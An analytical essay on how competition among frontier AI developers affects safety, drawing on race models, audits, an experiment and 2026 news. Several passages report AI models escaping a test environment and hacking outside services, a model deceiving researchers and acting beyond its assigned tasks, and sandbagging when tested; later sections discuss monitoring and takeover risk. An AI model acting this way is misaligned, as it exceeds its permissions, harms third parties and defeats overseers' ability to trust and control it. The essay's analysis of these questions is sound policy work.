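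OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A developer that caused such a disaster might be able to pay for only part of it. For example, a developer worth $300 billion that caused $1.2 trillion in damage could pay for at most a quarter.

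*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that a monopolist's incentives match society's if its share of the harm equals its share of the benefit. If customers gain $3 for every $1 of the developer's profit, the developer keeps a quarter of the benefit and should bear a quarter of the harm. If it had to pay for all the harm, it would be too cautious. Competition can distort these incentives by rewarding whoever releases first.

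### Lasting leads, scarce chips and hidden failures

Choi and colleagues give several reasons why an early lead in AI might last. Users' questions and corrections help a developer improve its model, which attracts more users. A developer with a better model can use it to speed up research on the next one. Switching is also costly for customers who have built their work around one company's AI, which would make it harder for them to leave over an unreliable model.

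Unlike a failing airline, the leading developers are not short of money. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes their multi-billion-dollar valuations and rising pay. But their computing power is limited, and Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, points out that serving customers, improving models and making them safer all use the same chips. A rich developer may therefore still have to choose between safety and speed.

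Serious failures can also stay hidden inside a company. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. After OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had broken into real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

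### Who checks the developers

At OpenAI, a group of company leaders recommends what safeguards a model needs. Senior management can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) compares such arrangements with Boeing's delegated certification of the 737 MAX, because AI developers define and run the tests that determine whether their own models are released. The paper's three historical cases are all famous disasters, so the comparison does not show how often self-checking fails.

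Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026). The companies will choose their own auditors, as bond issuers choose the agencies that rate them. They must hire the auditors a month before the minimum standards for their internal controls are due. Gan adds that the agreement behind the audits, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, sets no penalties and does not limit how fast companies develop AI.

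Reforms like those in the Gujarat trial, such as randomly assigning auditors and repeating measurements, could strengthen these audits. Repeating a test should be easier for AI than for bond ratings, since another auditor can run it on the same model within days. But a model that can detect that it is being tested may behave differently in real use. OpenAI listed this problem, which it called sandbagging, among the risks it was still studying in 2025.

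Developers also face some laws they cannot easily escape. OpenAI (2026) says its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU AI Act's code of practice. A developer that moved its headquarters would still have to follow European rules if it sold its models in Europe, just as a ship that changes its flag still faces port inspections. But the July break-ins happened during testing, so a rule that applies only when a model goes on sale could not have prevented them. Some developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, which lets anyone run a copy even where the developer sells nothing.

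| Condition | What happened in older industries | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers see the risk | Carmakers improved what crash ratings measured, while buyers of generic drugs could not see factory quality | Customers see everyday errors but not catastrophic risk, and Saeri and colleagues found that experts think users and the public are most exposed |
| The firm bears the harm | Nuclear plants lost revenue when they malfunctioned, while trucks mostly killed people in other vehicles | Choi and colleagues assume that developers bear only part |
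| Being first pays | Boeing gave up an all-new aircraft to avoid losing orders | Choi and colleagues describe several ways an early lead could last |
| Money is short | Less profitable airlines had more accidents, especially small ones | Felstead describes rich companies, but Gan notes that safety and research compete for chips |
| The firm chooses and pays its checker | Garages with nearby rivals passed more cars | Reuters reports that six companies will hire their own auditors |
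| Firms can escape the rule | Shipowners changed flags but still faced port inspections | OpenAI cites Californian and European rules, while Gan notes that the White House Accord has no penalties |
| Failures come to light quickly | Reactor faults showed at once, but mortgage ratings took years to fail | Axios reports that Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its models after OpenAI did |

### What safety costs an AI developer

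Researchers use the term alignment tax for the extra cost, delay or loss of performance from making an AI system behave safely and as intended. Monitoring is one part of this tax. After the July break-ins, OpenAI said that its new monitoring, which looks for signs of dangerous behavior inside a model as it works, adds about 20% to the compute a task needs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). With the same number of chips, a training run that used to take 100 days would take 120. TechSpot adds that if staff cannot rule out a breach within 30 minutes of an alert, they must pause the activity.

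The delay to a company's overall progress may be smaller. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of compute. On those assumptions, if a similar burden fell on all of a developer's research, 18 months of progress would take about 19 months. Even a month matters when rivals release models often. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and two other models in September 2026, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

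Some safety work helps a developer compete. Training a model to follow instructions makes it easier to control and more useful, so a developer would do it even if it cared only about sales. Competition is more likely to make developers cut work that customers never notice, such as monitoring a model during training.

### Signs that developers have given way

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set four conditions: it would confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause when it appeared.

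The clause would let OpenAI lower its safeguards in response to another company's low standard, which is how a race to the bottom begins. The condition about overall risk may offer little protection, because once one dangerous model is on the market, a second may add little danger. Several developers could therefore each meet the condition while all of them weakened their safeguards. But the clause permits OpenAI to do this but does not require it, and the promise to announce any change would make it harder to do quietly. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, though it still used the existing one in September to classify its Astra model.

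In February 2026, Time magazine reported that Anthropic had dropped its promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told the magazine that such unilateral promises made little sense while competitors pressed ahead. This is more direct evidence of competitive pressure than OpenAI's clause, because Anthropic gave up an existing promise and named its rivals as a reason. But it doesn't show that Anthropic then released a model it would previously have held back.

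Evidence about testing is harder to interpret. The Decoder mentions reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, released in 2023. OpenAI's framework says that more frequent releases call for tests that staff can run quickly and often. Automation may have let OpenAI do as much testing in less time, just as American airlines overhauled jet engines less often without more engine shutdowns. But a quick test may miss a danger that testers would find only after weeks of experimenting with a model.

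OpenAI may also have cut the staff who assess catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI said the team still existed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped in July. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. This lapse is more like Railtrack's ignorance of its cracked rails than a decision to accept a known danger. However, the cost of monitoring gives a developer some reason to assume it is unnecessary.

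### Signs of restraint

Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026) that OpenAI had also canceled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. OpenAI confirmed the decision, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Gangwar reports that the model had tried to deceive researchers and had acted beyond its assigned tasks.

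Customers would notice both faults, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold the model back. It was also already selling GPT-6 Astra, which made the delay less costly. The cancellation shows that a leading developer will sometimes accept a delay despite competition, but it is weaker evidence of how a developer would respond to dangers that customers cannot see.

OpenAI's pauses in training are better evidence on those dangers. In August it paused one kind of training for about two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, said Astra was its first model to meet the framework's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. At that level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI launched the model later that month, having decided for itself both that Astra was dangerous and that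 its new safeguards were good enough.

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026) reported that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training to limit misuse. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. Some customers might have paid for the lost skill, and the victims of an attack would mostly be people who were not Moonshot's customers, so everyday market discipline does not easily explain the decision. But the previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement.

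Competition may even have sped up some safety work. Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that pressure to release new models gave developers strong reasons to build better alignment tools. One example is Petri, an AI system that tests another model in realistic conversations, trying to provoke deception, sabotage or other bad behavior. A separate model then scores the result. Scores for misaligned behavior fell sharply in 2025 at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as their models became more capable.

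Rinehart says that xAI was "a different story altogether", although it competed in the same market. Competition therefore does not push every developer toward alignment. The scores also cover only behavior the test can provoke, and Anthropic, one of the companies that did well, built the test. Carmakers also improved what crash tests measured, but several left the passenger's side weaker. Rinehart warns that the trend may not continue as models become more powerful. His article appeared three months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

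### Models of a race between AI developers

In Choi and colleagues' model, two firms can both release too early even when each would prefer that both wait. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how. Two firms have similar AI products, with an 80% chance that both are safe and a 20% chance that neither is. Each firm can release its product now or test it first, and the tests always reveal whether it is safe. A safe product earns the industry $10 million in the first period and $100 million in the second. A firm that releases an unsafe product pays $60 million in damages. Firms that release at the same time split the market equally, but a firm that releases alone in the first period keeps 80% of the market in the second.

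| Average profit, in $ millions | Rival tests first | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| The firm tests first | 40 | 16 |
| The firm releases now | 60 | 32 |

A firm earns more by releasing now, whatever its rival does, so both release untested products and earn $32 million each. If both had waited, each would have earned $40 million. The early lead causes this result. If the firms always split the second-period market equally, a firm that released first would earn only $36 million, and both would test.

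Firms may also wait too long to release a product. If tests reveal little, releasing it may be the best way to find out whether it is safe, and each firm would rather let the other take that risk. Choi and colleagues show that one or both firms may then hold back even though their combined profits would be higher if both released. This part of the model assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product and prevent further harm.

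In a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, developers divide their resources between speed and safety. As more firms join the race, each puts a larger share into speed, according to UChicago Harris (2026). Firms may keep racing even when they expect the prize to do more harm than good, because a catastrophe would hurt them whether they took part or not. Limiting developers' computing power can also backfire in the model, because if there are only a few firms, extra resources may let them put more into safety as well as speed.

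Gan tries to estimate how much the race matters. In an illustrative scenario, three competing developers take 18 months to go from AI that automates AI engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that served the developers' joint interests would lengthen this period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. Requiring every developer to spend a quarter of its compute on safety, with no limit on speed, would cut it only to 54%.

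Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the strength of competition in the model to make developers race at that speed, so the result cannot show that real developers do. In the model, no level of competition can explain that speed by itself if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%.

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, if one developer can convince its competitors that it will be cautious, they should slow down too. In Gan's model, however, competitors slow down only partially, and one developer's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds them all.

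### An experiment with human players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants in a simple race and asked each to choose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the player forward 1 step, while an unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. But each unsafe choice also raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying the race. The race lasted at least five rounds, and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

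Both of the main predictions the researchers registered in advance failed. People did not play more safely when the maximum chance of a setback was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in the choices of 338 participants and found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, with odds about 1.8 times as high in one version of the analysis. Players who had fallen behind also chose it more often than those who were ahead.

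The finding about opponents held up in several versions of the analysis. The finding about falling behind was weaker and depended partly on which other factors the researchers included. The researchers found both patterns after their predictions had failed, so another experiment should test these patterns before anyone relies on them. The players also risked only their own rewards, while an AI developer's mistakes can harm people who have no part in the race. The experiment therefore suggests how rivals may react to each other, but it provides little evidence about how much developers care about harm to others.

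### Calls for a shared slowdown

Developers say it is hard to slow down alone. In June 2026 Anthropic said that slowing AI development worldwide would probably be good if it were possible, and OpenAI's leaders published a similar statement a week later, according to Gizmodo. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking for tools to help the world pace AI development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said they wanted the option to slow down later, not an immediate pause (Fortune, 2026). One signer, Leo Gao of OpenAI, thought that survival depended on coordinating to slow down (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

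On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the company wants shared rules so that cautious developers do not fall behind. The proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

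The models predict such calls, since a company may want a rule for everyone that it would not follow alone. But asking for a rule commits a company to little, and strict rules could also protect today's leaders from new competitors. Companies' actions are better evidence. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after another AI agent escaped, "at a real competitive cost". If so, a developer can stop alone for a short time, at least after a frightening incident. Neither of OpenAI's pauses tests whether a developer could hold back for a year while its rivals continued.

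American competition law may make it harder for developers to agree on safety measures. Felstead warns that even unfounded fear of an antitrust case could deter them from working together on safety. An agreement to delay new models, for example, could look like a cartel restricting supply. Carmakers did make a joint pledge on automatic braking, but they made it with their regulator, and it did not limit how fast they could launch new cars.

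### Where AI differs from the older industries

AI has no accident record comparable to that of airlines or railways, and even if past models were safe, the next one may not be, because it can have new abilities. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured written arguments that a training run is safe, like those used in other dangerous industries, but acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power.

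Regulators of older industries could tighten their rules after disasters such as the DC-10 crash or the tanker spills. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) points out that humanity could not learn the same way from a catastrophe that drove it extinct or permanently ended its control over its future. Such a risk could therefore be unacceptable even if AI developers were no more careless than airlines.

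Other differences favor AI. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw or correct it within hours, whereas airlines had to ground their 737 MAXs for many months. This advantage disappears once the developer publishes the model's weights, because it cannot recall other people's copies. The advantage also depends on the developer keeping control of the model, which OpenAI failed to do in July.

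The heads of AI companies would themselves suffer in a global catastrophe, unlike a shipowner whose tanker pollutes a distant coast. That gives them a personal reason for caution that leaders in most older industries lacked. In Gan's model, this reason isn't enough, because each developer still considers only its own share of the danger it creates.
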